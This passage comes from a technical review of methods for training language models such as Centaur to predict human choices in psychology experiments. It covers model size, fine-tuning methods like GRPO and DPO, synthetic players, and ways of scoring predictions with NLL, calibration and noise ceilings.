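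Performance on new experiments depends on more than size, however. Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.82 on the 18 experiments, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.79. Nearly all of the difference comes from one task in which people reported the probability of an electric shock as a number. Without that task, the two models score about the same, so a newer base model can make up for having a fifth of the parameters. But only Centaur did clearly better than guessing on a task in which people checked arithmetic. Its NLL was 0.55, compared with 0.69 for guessing and between 0.66 and 0.72 for the eight smaller models.

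The right model size depends on what the model is for. A model with one or two billion parameters is enough to estimate how predictable people are in a bandit task like those in Psych-101, and training it takes a few hours. To predict behaviour in a new kind of experiment, it is better to use the largest recent base model the budget allows, and to check whether fine-tuning improves its predictions.

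### What nobody has varied yet

The most important untested setting is the number of distinct experiments, which Oh and Gobet held at 160 while they varied the number of people. Their models' performance was close to a plateau on familiar tasks but far from one on new tasks, which suggests that adding more varied experiments would help more than adding participants. A direct test would train one model on 20 experiments, another on 40 and so on, then evaluate them all on the same new experiments.

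They also used adapters throughout. Training all the weights of a small model could have shown whether the plateau near 0.51 comes from the adapters or from the data. Even then, a plateau would not show that the rest of human behaviour is random, because a different training objective might extract more from the same transcripts. In familiar experiments, a higher rank can substitute for a larger model, but they tested new experiments only at rank 16, so we don't know whether the same holds there. A higher rank could make predictions in new experiments worse by fitting the model more closely to the training tasks.

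### What the model loses

Training on choices can damage other abilities. Oh and Gobet compared their eight main models with the untuned versions on standard tests. Six of the eight got significantly worse at school-level mathematics problems. The smallest Qwen model lost 25 percentage points and the largest lost 12. Six of the eight also got worse at formal planning problems, by 4 to 15 points on average. Scores on tests of language and everyday reasoning barely changed. Scores on moral questions went up for some models and down for others, with no clear pattern.

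Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models can learn the new ability while keeping the old ones. The mathematics results are only loosely consistent with this, since the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost 5 points and the one with 8 billion lost 17. But Binz and colleagues found no general decline in Centaur, which is much larger than any of these.

The losses in ability hardly matter for predicting choices in familiar tasks. They matter more if a researcher uses a small fitted model in place of participants in a new experiment that involves adding up prices or planning several steps ahead, because a model that has become worse at arithmetic won't necessarily make the same mistakes that people make.

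## Other ways to make a model choose as people do

Centaur learned from individual choices, through adapters on every linear layer. Other researchers have trained much less of the network, trained it on a different signal, or left its weights unchanged and had it write a cognitive model as code. The training signal affects how to interpret the results, because each signal allows a model to score well in a different way without choosing as people do.

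### Fitting a regression to a frozen model

For the 2023 forerunner of Centaur, Binz and Schulz left all 65 billion parameters of Meta's LLaMA unchanged. For each choice they wrote a prompt with everything the participant knew at that point, ran it through LLaMA, and kept the activations of the final layer, a long list of numbers called an embedding. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the choice from a weighted sum of those numbers:

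$$p(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the embedding, and fitting changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

Their two training tasks were choices13k and the horizon task, a two-option bandit with short and long games. Psychologists use the horizon task to see whether people explore more when they have more plays left. Sixty people made 67,200 choices in it. The table shows the NLL per choice, calculated from the published totals. The hybrid model is a conventional cognitive model that combines several strategies for exploring.

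| | Same parameters for everyone | Adjusted for each participant |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | 0.432 | 0.360 |
| Regression on LLaMA's embeddings | 0.386 | 0.356 |

With the same parameters for everyone, the regression predicted 52 of the 60 participants better than any rival did. But psychologists usually give each participant their own parameters, and when Binz and Schulz did this for both models, the regression's lead shrank from 0.046 to 0.004. They conclude that the embeddings contain enough information to model individuals, which seems right, but a handwritten model does nearly as well. The individual adjustments also require other choices by the same person in the training data, so this result does not extend to new people.

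LLaMA's own predictions of these choices were close to guessing (0.688), so its embeddings contained information about human choices that its choices did not reflect. The main risk of the method is that a regression with thousands of inputs can find predictive information in a network that does not itself choose like a person.

In the third task, which Binz and Schulz kept out of training, people chose between an option described in words and one shown as a list of past outcomes. They relied mostly on the description, and so did the fitted model, while LLaMA gave both options equal weight. But every option in choices13k comes with a description, so the fitted model may simply have learned to rely on descriptions.

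### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a good prediction

Regression weights don't explain to a psychologist why people choose as they do. Zhu, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get an explanation along with the prediction. They had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write out its reasoning about two gambles and then predict what percentage of people would choose each. They trained it on 13,102 problems from choices13k and tested it on another 1,462.

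The dataset has no record of what people were thinking, so the model had no reasoning to imitate. Reinforcement learning gets around this because it needs only a score for the final answer. If a share $p_B$ of people chose gamble B and the model predicted $\hat p_B$, the reward was

$$R = 1 - |\hat p_B - p_B|$$

or zero if the two predicted shares did not add up to one. The model could earn a further 0.25 for giving exactly one answer in the required format, and another 0.25 if that answer came after the first 500 characters. The second bonus rewards writing something before the answer, whatever it is.

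The training algorithm was a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 12 in this case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{12})$$

Suppose 71% of people chose B and, to keep the example short, the model wrote four answers: 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Leaving out the format bonuses, their rewards are 0.79, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.81, which average 0.87. The third answer has an advantage of +0.12, so the algorithm makes all of that answer's text, including the reasoning, more probable. The first has an advantage of −0.08 and becomes less probable. The algorithm limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the original model.

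Reinforcement learning predicted about as well as supervised fine-tuning. Its mean squared error on the test problems was 0.0148, against 0.0144 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0155 for the Centaur-style version, and the differences were not significant. All three correspond to a typical error of about 12 percentage points, down from 26 for the original Qwen. An earlier neural network that took the gambles as numbers instead of text had a lower mean squared error, 0.0113. Training the model to reason with reinforcement learning took 80 hours on four H100 processors, while each supervised run took about five hours on a single A100.

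Reinforcement learning was also fragile. The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to problems where all the answers score about the same. With that version, the model learned to compute both expected values and then predict 50% for every problem, which is the most common human result in choices13k. Removing the division helped, but changing the reward did not. Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B did much worse with reinforcement learning (0.0526) than with supervised fine-tuning (0.0162), and its reasoning rarely included expected values.

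### Whether the reasoning explains people

The written reasoning affects the prediction. Zhu and colleagues removed the final answers and swapped the reasoning between the original and trained models. With the trained model's reasoning, the original model's error fell from 0.069 to 0.021. With the original model's reasoning, the trained model's error rose from 0.015 to 0.070, which erased the gain from training. However, they removed only the formatted answer at the end. The reasoning often built up to a prediction, so some of the swapped text may still have revealed the answer.

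Even if the reasoning produces the model's prediction, it may not describe what participants were thinking. The model predicts the share of people who choose B, say 71%, which is not something any participant had to estimate. The prompt also tells the model to act as a psychological theorist, and its reasoning reads like a theorist's. The most common ideas in it, by far, were expected value and risk aversion, followed by loss aversion and the certainty effect, all standard textbook concepts.

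The best reason for caution comes from a control experiment in which the team replaced the human choices with those of an artificial chooser that always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. The model's reasoning shifted towards expected value, as it should, but it still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which played no part in the data. The team suspects this happened because the prompt still asked about people. The reasoning can therefore include a mechanism that has nothing to do with the choices.

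Zhu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mostly brings out theories that were already in the model's training data. They doubt that a model trained only on text from before prospect theory, the best-known account of risky choice, would have produced the theory this way. The model's reasoning is better seen as a source of hypotheses, which a psychologist can turn into a cognitive model and test.

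### Survey experiments and preference pairs

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained their Socrates models to predict how a population will answer under each condition of an experiment. Their dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments on nationally representative American samples. Each prompt gives a participant's demographics, what that person read, and a question with a yes/no answer or a numbered scale.

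The team compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. The preferred answer $r^+$ is the participant's own. The other, $r^-$, comes from a randomly drawn participant who saw the same condition and question but answered differently. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{F'(r^+ \mid q)}{F(r^+ \mid q)} - \beta \ln\frac{F'(r^- \mid q)}{F(r^- \mid q)}\right)$$

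where $q$ is the prompt, $F$ the starting model, $F'$ the model in training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the participant's own answer gains probability relative to the other one.

The table shows how the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, performed on 40 experiments kept out of training. Accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale. Distance is how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Resampling the human answers gives a distance of about 0.125.

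| | Accuracy for individuals | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the most accurate distributions of answers but made individual predictions worse. These results are compatible. Suppose that 70% of people answer yes and their demographics don't help predict who they are. A model that always predicts yes is right for 70% of people but gets the distribution badly wrong. A model that predicts yes at random 70% of the time gets the distribution right but is correct for only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of people.

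DPO pushes a model towards the majority answer. In the same example, 70% of the pairs prefer yes, and the loss is lowest when the log-odds of yes have risen by $\ln(7/3)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this would multiply the starting model's odds of yes by about 4,800. A single pass over the data at a low learning rate stops far short of that minimum, and DPO did improve the distributions somewhat. However, unlike the NLL, the DPO loss is not lowest when the model's probability of yes is the true 70%. DPO is therefore a poor choice for a researcher who needs realistic variation between people.

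Written reasoning helped little here. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning with the participant's answer in its prompt, so the text is a rationalisation of that answer, not a record of the participant's thinking.

Kolluri and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three quarters of the conditions in their experiments and tested it on the rest. With written reasoning, the distance from the human distribution fell by 71%. They suggest that the model already captured how the treatments work and mainly needed to learn how people answer each question. But the improvement could also arise if most treatments have small effects, because a model could then do well by predicting the same distribution in every condition. Neither of their scores measures the difference between conditions, which is usually what an experiment is meant to find.

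Training on short answers can also narrow a model's abilities. In *BehaviorBench*, both supervised versions of Socrates scored 0% on multiple-choice questions from an economics contest, while the DPO versions scored 40% and 70%.

*Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) had the broader aims of predicting behaviour, inferring people's characteristics and applying behavioural science. Its training data include games played by about 69,000 people, questionnaires from 17,667 and, by Oh and Gobet's count, 2,703 research papers. The papers could cause leakage, since they may report the effects that the model is later tested on. The team shares the models only on request, which makes leakage harder for others to check.

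### Fine-tuning a generator of synthetic players

A fitted model can also produce training data for another model. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a computerised travel agent shows the player one of seven reviews of a hotel. The player scores by accepting good hotels and declining bad ones. The agent gains whenever the player accepts, so hiding bad reviews may benefit it. Each game has ten rounds, so the player can learn whether to trust the agent.

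The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on games played by 110 people and used it to simulate thousands of players. They then trained a small recurrent network on the simulated games and tested it on 100 other people, who faced the same six agents.

| What made the predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small network trained on 110 people | about 78% |
| Small network trained on 4,096 players from the original Llama 3 8B | 71.9% |
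| Small network trained on 4,096 players from the original Qwen2 72B | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, predicting directly | 79.6% |
| Small network trained on players from the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 80.1% |

Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning the generator on real people's decisions. Training a network on synthetic players added only half a percentage point over using the fine-tuned Llama directly, although the network takes much less compute to run.

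The synthetic players contain no new observations of people, so anything they add to the 110 real players must come from what the language model had already learned, including its mistakes. The small network cannot distinguish patterns in human play from those introduced by the language model, and it became overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.15. A model that gives its predictions a 95% probability but is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 0.15. Adding the original 110 players' data to the synthetic training data reduced the error to 0.08, while accuracy stayed at 80.1%.

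Shapira and colleagues compared five language models as synthetic players, before any fine-tuning, and found that the models that reacted to earlier rounds as people do produced the best training data. Models that reacted to the tone of the reviews as people do tended to produce worse data. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense in a game about trust.

### Training on choices or sums from a theory

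Nobody knows the true policy behind human choices, so it is hard to tell exactly what a model has learned from them. A researcher can avoid this problem by generating the choices from a theory. Prospect theory, for example, gives a gain of $x$ the value $x^\alpha$ and a loss of the same size the value $-\lambda x^\beta$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 is worth

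$$0.5 \times 100^{0.8} - 0.5 \times 2.25 \times 50^{0.8} \approx 19.9 - 25.7 = -5.8$$

if the chooser does not distort the probabilities. The simulated person turns the gamble down, although it gains $25 on average. After training on thousands of such choices, a model should turn down the same gambles, and the researcher can check every one. The artificial chooser in the reinforcement learning study served this purpose, as did the randomly drawn preferences that Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o.

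Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, left human choices out of the language model's training. They trained Arithmetic-GPT, a network of about 10 million parameters, from scratch on a million sums of the kind needed to compute expected values. In one version, the probabilities and amounts appeared in the sums as often as they do in everyday life, while in another they all appeared equally often. The researchers then froze the network and, like Binz and Schulz, predicted human choices with a regression on its embeddings, which was the only step that used human data.

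| Predictor | Variance explained in choices13k |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers, no answers and scrambled signs | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% |
| Embeddings from Llama 3 70B, given text | 66.2% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |

A tiny network trained only on arithmetic predicted people's choices better than one trained on a large part of the internet. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths attribute this to learning arithmetic with realistic numbers, but their results support only part of that explanation. Realistic numbers added only 1.5 points on this dataset, and uniformly distributed numbers did slightly better on one of their other datasets. The embeddings predicted choices better than prospect theory even when the network had no correct sums to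 learn from. Much of the success may come from combining a good representation of numbers with a flexible regression.

Some of the network's embeddings also showed human-like biases. Reduced to a single dimension, the embeddings for different amounts gave a steeper curve for losses than for gains, as in prospect theory. The best-fitting loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ was 1.4, compared with about 2.25 in people. The network had seen no human choices at that stage, so finding loss aversion in a fitted model does not prove that the model learned it from participants.

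A model can also be trained on choices generated by a psychological theory before it is trained on human choices. As Zhu, Yan and Griffiths recount, Bourgin and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model trained this way needed only a little human data to predict people's choices very well. However, the theory's mistakes may remain wherever the human data are too sparse to correct them.

### Having a language model write the cognitive model

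In 2025, Rmus and colleagues introduced GeCCo, which uses a language model, without fine-tuning it, to write small cognitive models as computer code. The prompt includes examples of participants' behaviour. A conventional fitting program finds the best parameters for each cognitive model, and the language model uses the scores to write improved versions. Oh and Gobet report that the resulting models matched or beat both Centaur and the best handwritten models in decision-making, learning, planning and working memory.

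The score is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of choices, and $\hat L$ is the probability that the model gives to all the choices together at its best-fitting parameters. A lower score is better. With 1,000 choices, each extra parameter adds 6.9 points, so it must raise $\ln \hat L$ by at least 3.5 to lower the score.

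The result is a short program that a psychologist can read, with parameters such as a learning rate for each participant. But the generated code also calculates its own likelihood, so a programming error can be mistaken for a better model. For example, a program that gave a probability of 0.9 to whichever option the participant chose would score extremely well without predicting any choices.

This problem occurs in practice. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a rival method, DisCo, and analyses where GeCCo's models break its validity rules. In the comparison, both methods had the same starting models and 200 candidates per run. GeCCo's code was checked for whether its probabilities agreed with the likelihood calculated from them, and any run whose final model was invalid was left out. Excluding those runs makes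 the scores meaningful, but the scores then do not reflect how often runs end in an invalid model.

Even valid code may reproduce a published psychological model from the language model's training data. This is fine for a psychologist who wants a good model of a dataset, but it weakens any claim that the method led to a new discovery.

### The methods compared

| Method | Training signal | Data needed | Interpretability | Main risk |
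|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on a frozen model | Recorded choices | Tens of thousands of choices in one task | Low | The regression finds information that the model does not use when it chooses |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | Closeness to the share of people choosing an option | Thousands of problems, each with many respondents | Readable text, but not a record of human thought | Plausible reasoning that has little to do with the choices |
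| Supervised training on survey experiments | Each participant's answer | Many experiments with demographic details | Low | The model learns typical answers but misses treatment effects |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | A participant's own answer over someone else's | The same | Low | Too little variation between people |
| Fine-tuned generator of players | Real games, then synthetic ones | About a hundred players | Low | Overconfidence, and copying of the generator's habits |
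| Theory-generated choices or sums | A theory's choices or correct arithmetic | No human data until the final fit | High for the training policy, lower after fitting to people | The theory's errors survive |
| Cognitive models written as code | BIC, with no change to the language model | Data from one task | High | Coding errors and reuse of published models |

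## Measuring how well the fitted model predicts choices

Researchers test a fitted model on people whose data they left out of training, and score it by the probability it gives to each response those people made. The model predicts each choice from the person's actual earlier choices rather than its own predictions, so its errors don't build up.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's NLL on 992,867 responses from such people was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a set of 14 cognitive and statistical models, each applied to the tasks it suits. The significance of Centaur's lead depends on how good the other models were.

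### What to compare the score with

Comparing the fitted model with the untuned base model shows what fine-tuning added, but the raw comparison can overstate the gain. A cognitive model divides all its probability among the allowed keys, while a language model can assign some to any other token. If a base model gives 20% to irrelevant tokens and splits the rest evenly between two keys, its NLL is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$, which is worse than random guessing (0.69), even though it also treats the two keys as equally likely. Rescaling the base model's probabilities so that the allowed keys add up to one removes this penalty.

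A predictor that repeats the last choice is also worth including. It has one parameter, the probability $\rho$ that people repeat themselves, and at the best value of $\rho$ its NLL is

$$-\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

If people in a two-option task repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a rule that always gives repeating a probability of 0.8 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50 per choice (using natural logs). A language model that scores 0.50 on that task therefore predicts choices no better than this rule, which ignores the payouts. Binz and colleagues included a tendency to repeat choices in several of their cognitive models but did not report it as a separate baseline.

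The fitted model should be compared with the best cognitive model for the task, scored on the same people and trials. In the horizon task, for instance, the experimenter dictates the first four presses of every game. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) left those presses out of the score because predicting them only requires following an instruction. Centaur and a standard learning model predicted the remaining presses about equally well.

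### New people in familiar experiments

Raw NLLs are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of options. Oh and Gobet therefore rescaled them as

$$\frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}}{\ln k}$$

which is 0 for guessing among $k$ options and 1 for perfect prediction. The table gives their averages for the 34 experiments that have both a cognitive model and a clear number of options.

| Kind of task | Experiments | Centaur | Cognitive models | Untuned Llama, 8 billion parameters |
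|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 8 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Multi-step planning and learning | 5 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Bandits | 12 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Memory | 4 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Learning categories and predictions | 3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Other | 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| All | 34 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Centaur does best in every row. But a small language model not trained on choices also did slightly better than the cognitive models overall, which suggests that the cognitive models were easy to beat. Some were very weak. In the preprint's results, the model for a task about which trees to plant in a garden has an NLL of 0.91, worse than the 0.69 that a coin flip would score. Prospect theory scores 0.66 on choices13k, barely better than a coin flip.

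Binz and colleagues report that Centaur leads in every experiment except the grammar test, where the winning "cognitive model" is just a table of how often people gave each answer to each question (1.41 against Centaur's 1.44). The preprint's results list a second exception, the horizon task, where the learning model scored 0.36 and Centaur 0.40. But the journal article's chart, which ranks the experiments by Centaur's lead, places the horizon task well inside the group that Centaur wins, so one of the two sources must be wrong or out of date.

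### Whether the cognitive models had a fair chance

Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants in an experiment and used it for every test participant. Namazova and colleagues point out that this puts cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person and test them on that person's remaining trials.

The models also differed in how much of the history they used. Centaur had the whole session in its prompt. The bandit models updated their values with each participant's payouts, and kept track of the last choice and how often the person had chosen each option. The models for gambles, delayed rewards and memory tasks used only the current trial, so they gave the same prediction for everyone who faced the same question.

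For example, suppose that half the people in an experiment press left 90% of the time and the other half press right 90% of the time, whatever happens. A model with one set of parameters for everyone and no access to past choices can do no better than predict 50% for each button, so its NLL stays at 0.69. A model that can use past choices also starts at 0.69, but each press gives it evidence of the person's type. Its expected NLL falls to 0.47 after one press and 0.41 after two, and eventually approaches 0.33, the score of a model given the person's type from the start. The second model predicts better without explaining any better why people press left.

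Binz and colleagues also write in the preprint that Centaur has to make inferences about the person behind a transcript to predict well. They tested how much this matters by having Centaur predict each response in choices13k, and in the choices between money now and money later, without the person's earlier responses. It then did only about as well as the cognitive models.

In these two experiments, Centaur's lead depends on the person's earlier responses, which in choices13k can include answers to the same question. The test may put Centaur at some disadvantage, because it was trained on whole sessions and may predict answers to isolated questions poorly. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat the lead as evidence of a better theory of how people weigh gambles or delays.

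Fitting cognitive models to individuals can close much of the gap, as it did for Centaur's 2023 forerunner. In a similar case from the Centaur article, people chose between two products using expert ratings. With shared parameters, the conventional model had an NLL of 0.19 and Centaur 0.06. The team later wrote a better model with two parameters per person. It matched Centaur on the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters (71.7 against Centaur's 72.5, lower is better). However, this comparison favours the new model, because the team fitted the personal parameters to the same choices that it used for the score.

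A fairer contest would let the cognitive model learn about the person during the session, as Centaur does. The researcher estimates how the parameters $\theta$ vary among the training participants, starts each new person with that spread, and updates it after every choice:

$$p(c_t \mid h_t) = \int p(c_t \mid h_t, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid h_t)\, d\theta$$

Here $h_t$ is the record so far and $c_t$ is the next choice. Both models would then start with no knowledge of the person and see the same history. The Centaur article has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the average lead would remain. I expect it would shrink most in tasks where people differ in stable ways, such as in patience or caution.

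### New experiments

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table shows the NLLs of their three main tests.

| Test | Responses | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three options in place of two | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | unclear |

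The test with the new cover story is very close to the training data. It replaces spaceships with magic carpets in the two-step task, where a first choice leads to one of two places and a second choice there may earn a reward. Centaur's NLL was 0.50 on the familiar version and 0.51 on the new one. The cognitive model, which does not take the story as input, went from 0.60 to 0.61. Centaur's predictions therefore do not depend on the word "spaceship", which is a useful but modest kind of generalisation.

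The three-option bandit is a little further from the training data, though it lies between familiar designs. Centaur's large lead over the cognitive model is weak evidence here, because the team took that model's parameters from the horizon task without refitting them. Parameters that suit one set of payouts and game lengths can fit another badly. Even the untuned Llama beat the cognitive model easily, so Centaur's gain of 0.20 over Llama is better evidence.

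Logical reasoning is the furthest from the training data, although that data included a grammar test from the same published study. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the absolute score is hard to interpret. Guessing at random among five answers, the usual number in a law school admission test, would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. But the grammar test mixes five-option questions with open-ended numerical estimates of participants' own scores, which are harder to predict. If the logic test does the same, Centaur may have beaten guessing on the questions and scored worse on the estimates, which an average over both would not show.

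In five of the team's six other tests, Centaur predicted significantly better than Llama. In the sixth, a task that requires a long sequence of decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

In later evidence from Psych-201, Centaur's average gain over its base model on tasks outside its training data was $d = 0.28$ (standard error 0.10, rough 95% interval 0.08 to 0.48). This result is not fully independent of the earlier tests, because the list of studies in Psych-201 includes the nine experiments used in them. The list also includes several further versions of the two-step task, which was already familiar from Centaur's training data. Grouping scores by distance from the training data would be more informative than reporting one average.

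Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which has no close counterpart in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, which changes from time to time. The team fitted a learning model, with the same four parameter values for everyone, to data from 80% of 375 students. It predicted the remaining students' choices better than Centaur did.

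This time the cognitive model had the advantage, because it had been fitted to data from about 300 people doing the same task, and Centaur had not been trained on any data from it. The two studies are relevant to labs in different situations. A lab that already has data from its task may do better with a small model written for that task, but a lab without data can't fit one, so its relevant comparison is between Centaur and a cognitive model whose parameters were fitted to other data.

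### What an average NLL can hide

An average over tasks can hide large differences, even between versions of one task. The published tables give a single value of 0.40 for Centaur on the horizon task, but when Oh and Gobet scored five horizon datasets separately, they got values from 0.15 to 0.58.

Very good scores need checking too. In one experiment, people uncover tiles on a seven-by-seven grid. The published NLL for Centaur is 1.87, but most of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models score between 0.00 and 0.09, which would mean they knew almost exactly which tile each person would pick. People are not that predictable. The likelier explanation is an error in the transcripts or the scoring, and a researcher who looked only at the overall average would miss it. (Oh and Gobet's main averages leave this task out, because it has no cognitive model to compare with.)

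The tiny p-values from the significance tests are weaker evidence than they appear. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama on held-out participants using a t-test with almost two million degrees of freedom, which treats every response as independent, even though responses from the same person are not. Averaging responses within each participant or experiment before testing would give a more accurate margin of error.

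NLL also combines accuracy and calibration, and a model can have one without the other. Accuracy is how often the person picks the option the model rates most likely. Calibration is how well the model's probabilities match actual frequencies, so that options given a 70% probability are chosen about 70% of the time. If people press left half the time, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict individual choices. An overconfident model can always give the highest probability to the option people choose most often and still have a very poor NLL, because it gives too little probability to the other options they sometimes choose.

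To measure calibration, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall into bin $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence and $\text{acc}_b$ the share that came true. A low value for the whole dataset can still hide overconfidence in one task and underconfidence in another, so the calculation should be repeated for each task.

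Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling makes predictions less extreme when $T$ is above 1, without changing which option is predicted as most likely. With two options and $T = 3.5$, for example, 95% becomes 70%. A researcher can choose $T$ using data from a separate group of participants and then compare the corrected models. If the difference in NLL disappears, it was due to one model's overconfidence, whereas a remaining difference means that the models' predictions carry different information about the choices.

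Response times offer indirect evidence that Centaur's probabilities reflect how uncertain people are. People tend to respond more slowly when they are about equally likely to choose any of several options. Binz and colleagues tried to predict nearly four million response times from how evenly each model spread its probability across the options. The statistical model based on Centaur accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. Those percentages include stable differences that the statistical model estimates separately, such as some people being slow throughout, so the gap between models matters more than the 87%. The result suggests that Centaur spreads its probability more evenly on choices where people hesitate, but it does not show that people choose an option 70% of the time when Centaur gives it a probability of 70%.

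### Estimating the noise ceiling

A perfect NLL of zero is out of reach if people choose partly at random. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* nevertheless treats zero as perfect prediction, and uses a fitted learning model as a stand-in for the human baseline. Neither gives the limit. The learning model shows how far one theory gets, and Centaur predicts the same task better. What a researcher needs is the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach. (Since lower NLLs are better, it is really a floor.)

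One way to estimate it is to look at repeated choices. If a share $q$ of responses to the same problem favour option B, no model that knows only the problem can have an expected NLL below

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

With few responses, this estimate is too low on average, because a small sample tends to be split less evenly between the options than the population is. For $n$ independent responses and $k$ options, the average error is roughly $(k-1)/2n$. With 15 people and two options, the error is about 0.03, which is larger than the total gain on familiar tasks from making Oh and Gobet's models 23 times larger.

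The ceiling also depends on the information the model is given. Suppose half the people always choose A and half always choose B. Across people, $q$ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.69, but a model given each person's first choice can predict the rest perfectly. Centaur "substantially" exceeded the estimated ceiling in both experiments where Binz and colleagues calculated one, because it used the context of each choice and their estimate ignored it. When they removed the context, Centaur reached only about half of the ceiling, so its predictions from the problems alone could still improve a good deal.

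Asking the same person the same question several times gives a ceiling on how well a model can predict that person's choices, but people may remember their answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The method doesn't work in learning tasks, because no two trials have the same history. Most of Psych-101 consists of tasks where earlier trials affect later choices.

For those tasks, researchers can train a flexible model on a large dataset and treat its score as the ceiling. Oh and Gobet describe a 2023 study by Kuperwajs and colleagues that did this with 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game four-in-a-row. The network's predictions revealed systematic failures in a cognitive model of planning that were not visible in the raw data. Oh and Gobet propose using their own fine-tuned models in the same way, but only for experiments like those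 the models were trained on. They call such estimates unvalidated for new experiments.

The logic works in one direction only. The expected NLL of any model is

$$\text{NLL} = H + D$$

where $H$ is the true randomness of the choices, given what the model may know, and $D \ge 0$ is the model's own error. A score of 0.50 shows that people are at least that predictable. It can't show that they are no more predictable, because nobody observes $H$ and $D$ separately.

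Using a fitted language model as the ceiling for fitted language models is therefore circular. The reference model scores 100% by definition, and others trained on the same transcripts with the same loss will come close, even if they all miss the same things. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that their models' plateau on familiar tasks may come from the training method. The grammar test shows that this is a real possibility, because the simple table of common answers scores 1.41 there, better than their best models' 1.43. A table could beat a true ceiling only by luck in the sample.

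A reference model of a different type, such as a recurrent network trained only on the task, is less likely to miss the same patterns as the fitted model. Simulated participants remove this problem. Namazova and colleagues generated choices from a learning model with known parameters, so they knew the true probability of every choice and could calculate the best possible score. This tests whether a language model can recover one particular policy, but it doesn't measure how predictable real people are.

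## Checking whether the fit comes from the task or from the training procedure

In the earlier example of a two-option task, people repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A rule that always gives a repeat a probability of 0.8 has an NLL of 0.500, compared with 0.693 for guessing. If a fitted model scores 0.450 when its prompt contains the instructions, options, payouts and earlier choices, it improves on guessing by 0.243. The repetition rule improves on guessing by 0.193, which is 79% of the fitted model's improvement, without using any information about the task.

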